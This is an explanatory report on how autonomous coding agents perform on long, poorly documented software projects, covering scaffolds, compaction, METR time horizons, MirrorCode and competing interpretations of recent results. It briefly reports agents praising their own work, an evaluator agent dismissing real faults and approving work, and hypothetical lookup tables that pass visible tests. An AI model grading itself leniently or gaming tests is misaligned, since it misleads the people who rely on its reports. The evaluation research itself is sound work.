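# What autonomous coding agents can do on long engineering projects with little documentation

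## How coding agents work on long projects and how the work is measured

A coding agent is a language model that writes and corrects software by repeatedly running commands, editing files and reading the results until it has something to hand over. Early tests used small tasks, such as fixing one bug in an existing program. Researchers and companies now also set projects that would take a person days, weeks or months, often with so little documentation that the agent has to work out what the software should do. People disagree about how far agents get on these projects, partly because they mean different things by a "long" task and partly because similar scores can be based on very different rules.

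### The loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"), turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on the working directory and on file and network permissions, and finally the user's request. The model processes text as tokens, which are fragments of words. It outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

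Suppose a program crashes on empty files. In its first few passes through the loop, the agent might read the source code and write a short plan. It might change a function in a later pass, run the tests in the next one, and then make another change in response to the error message. Reading, planning, editing and testing all happen in the same loop rather than in separate stages, and the model's latest output determines which comes next.

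A run can therefore end with the job half done, because a closing message stops the loop whether or not the software works. This used to happen a lot. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted 32 failed runs of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and put 16 of them down to the agent abandoning the task too early. (Their employer, METR, is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.)

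### When a run lasts for days

The prompt grows with every pass, and a few hundred tool calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call, counting both input and output. Codex handles this with compaction, in which the scaffold replaces a conversation that has passed a certain threshold with a much shorter list of items representing what has happened so far. The model then continues from that list. In an early version, the user had to start compaction by typing a command, and the model then wrote a summary. According to Bolin, compaction now runs automatically.

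Compaction loses information, and nobody can be sure beforehand which information will matter. A remark about date formats that looked trivial on the first day may determine whether a test passes on the third. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* treats this as the method's central weakness, because discarded information can't be recovered unless someone has stored the original. Anthropic's service keeps the full event log outside the context window, where the agent can reread parts of it.

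Agents can also keep notes in files. AI Engineer (2026), in its account of a talk by Anthropic staff, describes a first agent that turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. The agent also creates a progress file, a set-up script and a Git repository, which records successive versions of the code. The scaffold can then clear the context window completely and start a new agent, which reads these files and continues the work. An engineer at Anthropic found such resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop work too early as the window filled, even with compaction. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. Findings about scaffolds therefore go out of date quickly, and a score always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

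Some scaffolds split the work among several agents. In the same engineer's design, a planner expanded a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults. The engineer used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work when they graded it. Given the same request, a single agent produced a game in which the characters ignored the player's input. The three agents produced a game that roughly worked, at more than 20 times the cost. This is a single comparison judged by the person who built the system, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how much it helps. Those agents mostly took turns, but agents can also run in parallel when their tasks don't depend on each other (InfoQ, 2026).

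Model providers charge by the token, so evaluators usually cap spending. Costs vary widely. On a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of single bug fixes, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists about $1.29 and ten minutes per task for the leading model. The Anthropic engineer's later build of a music production program took about four hours and cost $124. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, in which agents rebuild whole programs, allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10, even for tasks that would take a human weeks. When an agent fails under such a cap, it is hard to tell whether it was unable to do the task or ran out of budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a check for this problem among the steps of an evaluation.

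### Where the agent learns what to build

If a running copy of the program exists, the agent can feed it inputs and record the outputs. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from an executable file and its documentation, relies on this method. The outputs show exactly what the program does, but only for the inputs the agent tries, so the agent can miss behaviour that depends on a rare combination of options. The program's help text narrows the search by listing commands and options, but it usually has much less detail on how the program handles malformed input.

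Sample tests and example files give pairs of input and correct output. One task in Kwa and colleagues' study provides example files in two data formats and requires a script that converts one format into the other, so the agent has to infer the conversion rules. People took 56 minutes to complete it. Inferring rules from examples is difficult because several different rules may fit all the examples.

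Surrounding code helps an agent extend or repair a program because it shows what a missing function receives and what the rest of the program needs it to return. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks by how much of this information they give the agent. Commit0, one of the benchmarks that provide the most, keeps the project's structure and the names and inputs of its functions, and leaves the agent to fill in the missing code.

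The remaining source of information is a person, who may know things that aren't written in any file. Tests with real users are slow and hard to repeat, so Peng and colleagues built a simulated user. They wrote a detailed requirements document for an existing open-source project, removed some of the details, and stored those details as records. The agent starts with the vaguer document and can question a second model, which plays the user and can answer only from the records. The final tests may depend on details the agent never asked about.

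### Long, open-ended and underspecified tasks

A long task takes a skilled person a long time and cannot be split into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

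An open-ended task can have many good answers, with no fixed list of correct ones to compare them with. For example, METR asked models in 2026 to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In an underspecified task, someone has a definite result in mind, but the instructions leave part of it out. Peng and colleagues give the example of a request for a file parser (a program that reads a file and extracts its structure) that does not list all the formats and edge cases it must handle. The parser might take only an afternoon to write, whereas rebuilding a large program from a complete manual could take months without being underspecified. The request for a retro game maker was both underspecified and open-ended, which is one reason a person had to judge the result.

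### Scoring

The strictest common rule counts a task as fully resolved only if the software passes every test. A looser rule reports the share of tests passed. A program that passes 1,999 of 2,000 tests scores zero under the first rule and 99.95% under the second. The strict rule suits a program that other software will depend on, because one wrong output can break that software. The share of tests passed shows how close the attempt came, but it can overstate the program's quality. Easy tests may far outnumber hard ones, so a program can pass most tests while lacking a feature that users need.

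The meaning of a test score depends partly on whether the agent could see the tests. Agents can run visible tests as often as they like while they work, but evaluators keep hidden tests back for the final score. Without hidden tests, an agent could pass by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each known input and does nothing else useful. In *ICAE-Bench*, the agent can obtain roughly one or two example cases for each feature. The hidden cases include the rest of the cases from the original project's tests, plus new ones for boundary values and other awkward inputs. Hidden tests still check only what their writers thought of, and they mostly check what the program does rather than how it is written, so code that passes them all may be very hard to maintain.

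Other tasks require the agent to improve a measured quantity. In one METR task, the goal is to make a tool that simulates stock trades run thirty times faster while keeping all its functions. Such scores have no natural pass mark, so for a set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, Kwa and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

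When no test or measurement captures what people want, someone has to judge the work, which is slow and subjective. Giving that job to a model causes other problems. At first, Anthropic's evaluator agent found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. The engineer compared its verdicts with his own over several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. The choice between tests and judgement also changes the results. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. This is why easy-to-verify tasks, which a computer can check automatically and with little compute during the work, need separate treatment. On these tasks, the agent can test its own progress hundreds of times before anyone else reviews it.

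### The time horizon

Pass rates from different benchmarks are not on a common scale. METR tries to provide one with its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people take.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each agent several times on every task. Then it fits a curve to the results:

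$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8. In the original study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

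The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours for one agent whose horizon fell in that range. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

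METR's task lengths also depend on who is timed. The professionals METR times start each task without prior context, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

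The same multiple of human time can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

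Time horizons are a less reliable measure for projects of weeks or months. From May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Longer tasks alone may not settle what a very long horizon means. In January METR (2026) pointed out that most months-long human work involves other people, while its tasks at the time were all self-contained. Those tasks could not show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could substitute for an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager or for one who needs no feedback at all.

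### From bug fixes to whole programs

For some years the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench, in which an agent receives a real bug report or request from an open-source project and must write a patch, a set of changes to the existing code, that passes the project's unit tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers. By 1 September 2026 the best score Vals AI had recorded on it was 97.0%, with the top three models four tasks apart, and Vals AI had stopped running it on new models. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of ability on long projects, because 455 of the 500 tasks are rated at under an hour of human work and only three at more than four hours. The tasks also start from a program somebody else has designed. Epoch AI points out that rebuilding a program from nothing means designing its whole structure,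 and a poor early choice can make every later feature harder to add. Benchmark designers moved to whole programs to test that kind of work, and to get tasks long enough that the best agents would still fail some of them.

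## Three readings of what agents can now do

In the first months of 2026, coding agents produced several programs that would have taken one person weeks or months, including a C compiler, a web browser and a rebuilt version of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. In the same period, METR estimated that the best model it had tested could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, half the time. These findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of task, but people explain the gap in different ways. Some attribute it to how easily the agents could check their work. Others point out that the largest projects copied existing software, or suspect that such projects are really many small jobs. These explanations lead to different guesses about how an agent would do on a long project without a ready-made test.

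### METR's estimates and where they stop

The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR first reported 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a blog post by a METR staff member, gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. At the low end of that interval, Opus 4.6 would be barely ahead of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. At the high end, it could do work that takes a person more than a week and a half.

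The interval is this wide because METR's suite had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Only 19 of its software tasks had an estimated human time of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR had also guessed human times, rather than measuring them, more often for long tasks than for shorter ones. These problems hardly mattered when METR began, because the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

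Kwa estimates in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and says it had grown by the time of Opus 4.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above that length, so the figure can't show how far Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.6. In June, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one.

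Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow to make, partly because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode together, but a METR staff member has written that its tasks were less like the rest of the suite than METR needed. Agents also seem to have mastered some of them before the benchmark was finished. The Planned Obsolescence post shows how quickly expectations moved. In January 2026, its author's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. A month later, the author guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours on the kind of task METR uses, and doubted that METR would be able to measure it.

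### Very large tasks that an agent can check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the type of task explains most of the gap. In the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, he describes what he calls ESNI tasks. An agent can check the results of these tasks easily and cheaply, and the work needs little "ideation", by which he means ideas that aren't already on the internet.

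A command-line program that converts one file format into another is a good example. A script can run it on thousands of files and compare the outputs within minutes, and the methods for reading such files are public. A program with a graphical interface fits less well because it is harder to test with a script. Greenblatt also expects more difficulty with software that runs many processes at once or depends on elaborate algorithms. Such programs are hard to build in small steps because somebody has to understand the whole before the parts will work.

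In his account, checking helps both during training and while the agent works. AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best when a computer can assign the scores. While working on a project, the agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A poor decision on the first day usually does little lasting damage, because a later test exposes it. If the tests might be wrong, several agents can each write their own. Without tests, an agent makes the same silly mistakes and has a hard time noticing them.

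Greenblatt thinks that checks during the run matter more than checks during training. He compares three groups of tasks: those that agents can check for themselves, those that only the company can check, during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to him to drop much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. This is his impression from using the models, and no experiment in his post separates the two effects.

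Greenblatt expects very fast progress because of the same argument. An agent that noticed and repaired all its mistakes could keep working indefinitely, so past some point each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the one before. He believes agents have passed that point on ESNI tasks, because mistakes on them are easier to spot.

As of 1 March 2026, he put the 50% horizon of publicly available models on ESNI tasks between a month and several years, assuming the agent may spend about as much on tokens and experiments as a person would cost. He estimates that this is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and considers a ratio well above 100 plausible. He had previously expected a ratio of about four. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of his range. The top of the range would need a ratio of several hundred. Horizons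 also differ widely between other kinds of task. Kwa reports that METR's method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Greenblatt concluded that a better scaffold, one that told the agent to write tests and work against them, would make at most a moderately big difference to the results on METR's suite. He thinks the remaining tasks are harder to check and to improve step by step, and that they expose real limits of the models.

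He also tried the idea himself, using a scaffold he had written. He gave it two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each, and he estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large closed-source product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. By his estimates, the agents did at most a third of the work required (12 months out of 3 person-years). Greenblatt hasn't said what the projects were, and he was the only judge. His trials support the claim that agents can keep making progress for a very long time, but they are weaker evidence that agents can finish projects of this size.

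He had other grounds too, including the C compiler and then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI. When the first MirrorCode results appeared in April, Jack Clark (2026) similarly concluded in *Import AI 453* that AI systems were better at certain types of coding task than most people thought. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in the matter.

#### The forecasts

In his nearest forecast, Greenblatt expects that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult ESNI tasks, but a 90% horizon of something more like hours or days. Both can be true because success depends mostly on which task the agent gets. An agent could complete half of all suitable projects that would take a person three years and still fail one in ten of the jobs that take a person a day.

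The forecast will be hard to grade. Nobody can time a person on a task that lasts ten years, so someone has to estimate the length. The forecast is also about tasks drawn at random from the whole category, but companies publish the projects that went well. One success on an enormous project at the end of the year would show that such projects are possible, but not whether agents succeed at half of them.

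His forecasts for AI research are less dramatic. He raised the probability that AI systems will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. By full automation he means that firing all the people would slow the work by only about 5%. He gives a 30% probability by the same date to a weaker milestone, at which a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median date for that milestone is early 2031. He says these numbers aren't very stable and that he moved them towards later dates within a week of thinking about it.

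### Known software with a ready-made answer

Sceptics point out that in the most striking projects, someone had already decided what the software should do. The definition of the C language specifies what a C compiler must accept, and existing compilers can be used to check it. An agent that rebuilds a tool can run the reference program to see how it behaves in any case, and get the result in a fraction of a second. On most projects, much of the work is finding out which cases matter, what to leave out and what a customer meant by a vague sentence. The test suite of a mature program reflects years of bug reports from its users, so an agent that receives it doesn't have to discover those problems itself. On this reading, the results show that agents can write a great deal of correct code towards a fixed target, but they give little evidence about whether agents can design something new, deal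 with unclear needs or maintain a program for years.

Some of the best evidence for the sceptical case comes from people who only partly agree with it, such as Greenblatt. He finds agents especially good at making drop-in replacements for existing software, but thinks their horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. Combined with his factor of 20, this means that agents' horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on ESNI tasks than on the everyday work of the companies that build them. In his experience, the main obstacle on less precisely specified software is often what he calls taste, the ability to make sensible decisions when the right one isn't obvious. He thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general ability to get things done.

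METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on everyday work, using real issues from open-source projects that the projects' own developers had also resolved. METR prepared a working development environment for each issue so that the agents could start at once. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could have used without changes. Those were models from early 2025, so their failure rate is now mostly of historical interest. The difference between working and usable code still matters, because most later results on very large projects are based on tests.

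*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that test suites such as HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks, contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to evaluate. If real long projects are fuzzier than the long tasks in a suite, the suite will overstate how well agents do long work. The essay proposes collecting fuzzy tasks from engineers' normal work. An engineer would save a copy of the code and a rough specification before starting a job. After the job was done, a model would turn these into a precise specification and grading criteria, which the engineer could check with little effort while still remembering the details.

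METR's own staff have a related worry. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating* (2026), one of the two METR staff interviewed, Beth Barnes or David Rein, says that METR's tasks and the models' training data resemble each other more than either resembles a random sample of economically useful work. METR therefore expects its suite to be an imperfect guide to such work. Task length may also be an imperfect guide to how often models succeed. Kwa mentions that on OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, models' success rates did not correlate with the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes.

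According to the same interview, people who design benchmarks often pick tasks because current models fail them, and scores on those tasks then tend to rise very fast. This is because AI companies start training for them, and because a task chosen for an odd weakness is likely to look easier when measured again. A sceptic's list of things that agents can't do this year is therefore a poor guide to what they won't be able to do next year.

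A project can be worth doing even when a ready-made answer exists. Companies pay engineers to move old systems to new languages, to replace a slow tool with a faster one that behaves identically, or to replace a product whose supplier has gone out of business. In all these cases, the old program can serve as the check. The sceptical reading is stronger as a claim about what the results leave untested than as an explanation of how the agents succeeded. Even with a fixed target, an agent writing 16,000 lines of code has to choose an internal structure and keep it coherent as the program grows.

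### Many small jobs

A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepted most of his observations but questioned how he measured length. Suppose you could hire any number of people, but each could spend only a fixed number of hours on the project before leaving for good. If each person would need only a few days for the project to succeed, the commenter argued, then an agent that completes it has shown that it can do jobs of a few days, however long one person working alone would have taken.

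Rebuilding a program suits such a relay of strangers very well when they have tests and a reference program. A newcomer picks one failing test and runs the reference program to see the correct behaviour, then writes the missing piece, runs all the tests to make sure nothing else has broken, and leaves. The next person needs to know almost nothing about the earlier work. Searching for security holes can work in a similar way, because different people can look in different places and concentrate on whatever seems promising. The commenter guessed that the true horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year.

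METR describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one hour. If the commenter is right, a large rebuild is closer to those thousand problems than to one long chain of reasoning, and would not count as a months-long task in METR's sense.

If the argument is right, agents should make many mistakes in anything the tests don't cover and write code that is hard to maintain, as a huge team of strangers would. The commenter saw roughly that pattern in the programs agents had rebuilt so far. Agents should also do worse on projects that such a team couldn't handle, even if AI companies can train models on them.

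Greenblatt agreed that the horizon, measured in the commenter's way, was reasonably likely to be only a few days. But he wrote that he hadn't assumed unlimited spending, since his estimates allowed the agents between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. More important, he argued, an AI with a short horizon on the commenter's scale could still have very large effects. For example, an AI might have a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after one week, where the team may use up to about 100 times the labour the project would normally need. Such an AI might speed up AI research a lot, whereas one with a one-week horizon in the ordinary sense would matter much less. He added that agents may become unusually good at taking over work from one another, because they absorb written notes far faster than people do. His own scaffold mostly just divides tasks into parts.

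The commenter later replied that dividing these particular tasks might not slow the work much, and agreed that the effects could be large. The two also roughly agreed on timing. The commenter thought even a more conservative projection would give two to four years until AI could strictly outperform people on projects done entirely on computers. They disagreed mainly about what agents would be bad at in the meantime. The commenter expected agents to learn less on the job, to stay close to the kinds of work they had been trained on, and to need close human involvement for longer. Neither had timed a relay of people on one of these projects, so the figure of a few days is a guess for both of them.

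Planned Obsolescence reached a similar idea from the other direction, by looking at how human work changes with length. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and splitting it between several people would make no sense because each step depends on the result of the last. A simple browser game takes a day and is still hard to divide because its parts keep interfering with one another. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years almost always should be. If this holds in general, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some planning and assigning work to the others.

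The post's author doubts that this will work completely. Splitting a six-month project into tasks that people could carry out without seeing the whole might itself take two months. People on a real project also benefit from a shared sense of its purpose that a list of tickets can't capture.

One of the author's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Up to about 20 hours, this is close to the time one person would need. Beyond that, the two times could diverge quickly, and horizons measured in one person's time would rise sharply even if the underlying skill grew steadily. Greenblatt also predicts a sudden rise, but attributes it to agents' ability to recover from their errors. So if horizons on easy-to-verify tasks do reach years by the end of 2026, that alone won't show which explanation is correct.

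### Where the readings disagree

The readings differ on several practical questions, including whether an agent can infer undocumented behaviour. If Greenblatt's argument is right, an agent should do this well while the reference program is available, because each guess is easy to check. On the relay-of-strangers reading, the agent would fix the failing tests one by one but miss any behaviour that no test covers.

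Agents could get the same scores from memory as from inference. Models train on enormous amounts of public code, so an agent might rebuild a famous program partly by recalling it. Greenblatt writes that some of the successes that changed his mind were on tasks with no helpful results online, but other people can't check this for his own two software projects because he has kept them secret. If agents do much worse on obscure programs of the same size, that would support the sceptics' description of these projects as reconstructions.

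Greenblatt expects that when tests are missing, agents will write good enough ones for themselves on many well-specified tasks, whereas the commenter's main example assumed that the tests already existed. An agent that has misunderstood what the user wants will probably put the same misunderstanding into its tests, and then pass them. When only a person knows the answer, the agent has to realise that it should ask.

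The agents also had some human help. Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on, and he reused much of it for other tasks. Later he had to remind the agents of the priorities, tell them to keep going when they thought they had finished, and prompt them to clean up their code. He thinks 15 minutes of tips for each day of running would help a lot. This help took almost no time compared with months of work. But Greenblatt used that time to choose the goal and notice when the work had drifted from it, and sceptics say the results don't test those abilities.

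The people quoted here agree most about maintenance. Greenblatt says the code from his two projects is low quality, though he has since found methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable. If such code gets harder to extend as it grows, an agent could finish a large project and then be unable to continue developing it.

The last disagreement is about how far any of this carries over to machine learning. Greenblatt also gave his scaffold an AI research task, to improve something experts had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months' on the software projects. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent long stretches waiting for experiments to finish. Some parts of AI research do fit his ESNI category. For example, an agent can write a fast version of a precisely specified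 experiment and compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct. He thinks most research at AI companies doesn't fit, because the experiments cost too much or need too much judgement. He expects even very strong performance on ESNI tasks to bring a moderate speed-up before the companies run into some other limit, though he is unsure how much of their work fits the category.

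## Rebuilding a program from its binary, manual and sample tests

MirrorCode is a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs that they can run but not read, and the score depends partly on tests they never see. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built it with METR, and the two published first results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June. It provides evidence on whether agents can infer undocumented behaviour, about which Greenblatt's argument and the relay-of-strangers argument lead to different predictions. The results favour Greenblatt's view for medium-sized programs but are much less clear for the largest ones.

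### What the agent receives

The benchmark has 25 command-line programs as targets. They include Unix utilities, tools for querying data files, interpreters, and software for bioinformatics, compression and cryptography. For each one, the agent gets the executable, the documentation and a set of visible tests. It can run the executable with any arguments, but it can't open the file to see how the program works.

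The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download libraries. The original programmers could import other people's code for routine tasks, but the agent has to write anything that doesn't come with the programming language, which makes the job larger than the original's line count suggests. The agent may also have to use a different language from the original's. The MirrorCode paper used six languages, so the agent might have to rewrite a Go program in Ada, for which much less public code exists.

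Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which Epoch AI took from the original projects' test suites, real-world data and cases that a language model helped write. Each test runs a command and compares the new program's output, including error messages, with the reference program's, character by character. If the original prints "1 files found", the copy must print the same ungrammatical text. Exact matching avoids having to judge the quality of the output, but the agent spends some effort reproducing quirks that no user would miss.

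On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden. The agent can call a tool at any point in its work to run the visible tests and see the results. For the final score, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the reference program, so a submission that sends its input to the original will fail. A program counts as solved only if the agent's version passes every test, visible and hidden.

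The hidden tests come from the same sources as the visible ones, so an agent has probably seen most features before scoring. Passing all the hidden tests is good evidence that the agent worked out general rules instead of memorizing answers, but it is weaker evidence about features that no visible test covers.

### How an agent infers undocumented behaviour

An invented utility, `tally`, counts the words in a text file. According to its manual, it prints each word with its count, most frequent first. The option `-n` followed by a number limits how many lines it prints, and `-i` makes it ignore case. The manual doesn't explain how `tally` orders words with equal counts or mention a third option, `-k`.

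The table shows one sample test, followed by six runs that an agent might try.

| Command | Words in the file | Output | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tally f` (sample test) | pear fig pear plum | 2 pear, 1 fig, 1 plum | Ties are in alphabetical order or in order of first appearance |
| `tally f` | pear plum pear fig | 2 pear, 1 plum, 1 fig | Ties are in order of first appearance |
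| `tally -x f` | pear plum pear fig | usage: tally [-i] [-k N] [-n N] FILE | An option `-k` exists and takes a number |
| `tally -k 2 f` | pear plum pear fig | 2 pear | `-k 2` keeps words that occur exactly twice, or at least twice |
| `tally -k 2 f` | fig fig fig pear pear plum | 3 fig, 2 pear | It keeps words that occur at least twice |
| `tally -i -k 2 f` | Fig fig plum | 2 Fig | `tally` merges the spellings before it applies `-k`, and prints either the first spelling or the capitalised one |
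| `tally -i -k 2 f` | fig Fig plum | 2 fig | It prints the first spelling |

The sample test fits two rules for ties, because "fig" comes before "plum" both in the file and in the alphabet. An agent that relied on the sample alone would have to guess, and could fail a hidden test if it guessed wrong. So the agent makes a file for which the two rules give different outputs, and runs the reference program on it once to see which rule the program follows.

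The agent finds the `-k` option by accident. Error messages count towards the score, so it tries `-x` to see how `tally` handles an option that doesn't exist. The error message lists `-k`, which isn't in the manual. The agent then runs `-k` on a file whose word counts it already knows. Each result rules out some explanations of what `-k` does and may raise another question, such as what happens when a user combines `-k` with `-i`.

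An agent can automate much of this by writing a script that generates thousands of small random files, runs both programs on each with random options, and reports any difference in output. When the outputs differ, the agent can shorten the file until only the part that causes the difference is left.

Random search can miss behavior, though. Ten on/off options give 1,024 combinations, even before the file's contents vary. If `tally` behaved oddly only when the file was empty and the user had set both `-k` and `-n`, a script that never produced an empty file would never find this. A skilled tester or a good agent would try empty files without prompting, but programs also have oddities that nobody would think to look for.

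### The gotree result

MirrorCode's best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for reading and editing phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from one another. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, but gotree still counts as unsolved under the strict rule.

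The score would be hard to explain if the agent had only repaired visible failures. Suppose gotree's share of hidden tests is close to the benchmark's average. Then about 680 of its tests were hidden, and the best versions got at least 679 of them right. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each hidden test, independently of the others, would pass all 680 only about half the time:

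$$0.999^{680} \approx 0.51$$

One misunderstood option can cause a dozen failures, so real errors aren't independent. The calculation still shows how accurate a rebuild has to be before a perfect score becomes likely.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as reporting that both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. An agent that does this in a language other than Go can't reproduce the original code from memory, although it could still remember how the original was organised. Epoch AI screened the programs for memorisation and doesn't think memory dominated the results.

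Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, or about 6 to 49 times as long as the 14 hours the agent took. In calendar time, the engineer would take 24 to about 200 times as long, because the agent doesn't stop at night or on weekends.

These ratios are only as reliable as the human estimate, which is weak. Epoch AI presents it as a belief, not a measurement, and the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom. There is little experience to base an estimate on, because programmers who want a new version of an open-source program would normally read its source code. The time needed would also depend a lot on the person, as it did when METR timed contractors and maintainers. A bioinformatician who uses gotree every week would start far ahead of a programmer who had never seen a phylogenetic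 tree.

Even 80 hours is more than six times METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, though success on one task can't establish a horizon. The middle of Epoch AI's range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 230 hours, close to the 240 hours that Greenblatt's factor of 20 gives for Opus 4.6. This agreement isn't independent support for the factor, because Greenblatt had seen early MirrorCode results before he settled on it.

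The $251 covers only the model's work. Epoch AI and METR had already chosen a program of suitable size, gathered its documentation, decided which functions were in scope and assembled 2,001 tests. A company replacing an old internal tool would have to do at least some of that itself, and for a single program the preparation could easily cost more than the run.

### Which programs agents could rebuild

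In the paper's June 2026 results, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. If every program counts equally, 56% is 14 of the 25 programs.

In the passages Clark quotes, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that scored over 99%. The remaining four never reached 99%. The difference between 14 and 17 matters to a user who can make several attempts, perhaps with several models, because they can compare each result with the reference program and keep the best one. The average solve rate is a better guide for someone who gets a single attempt.

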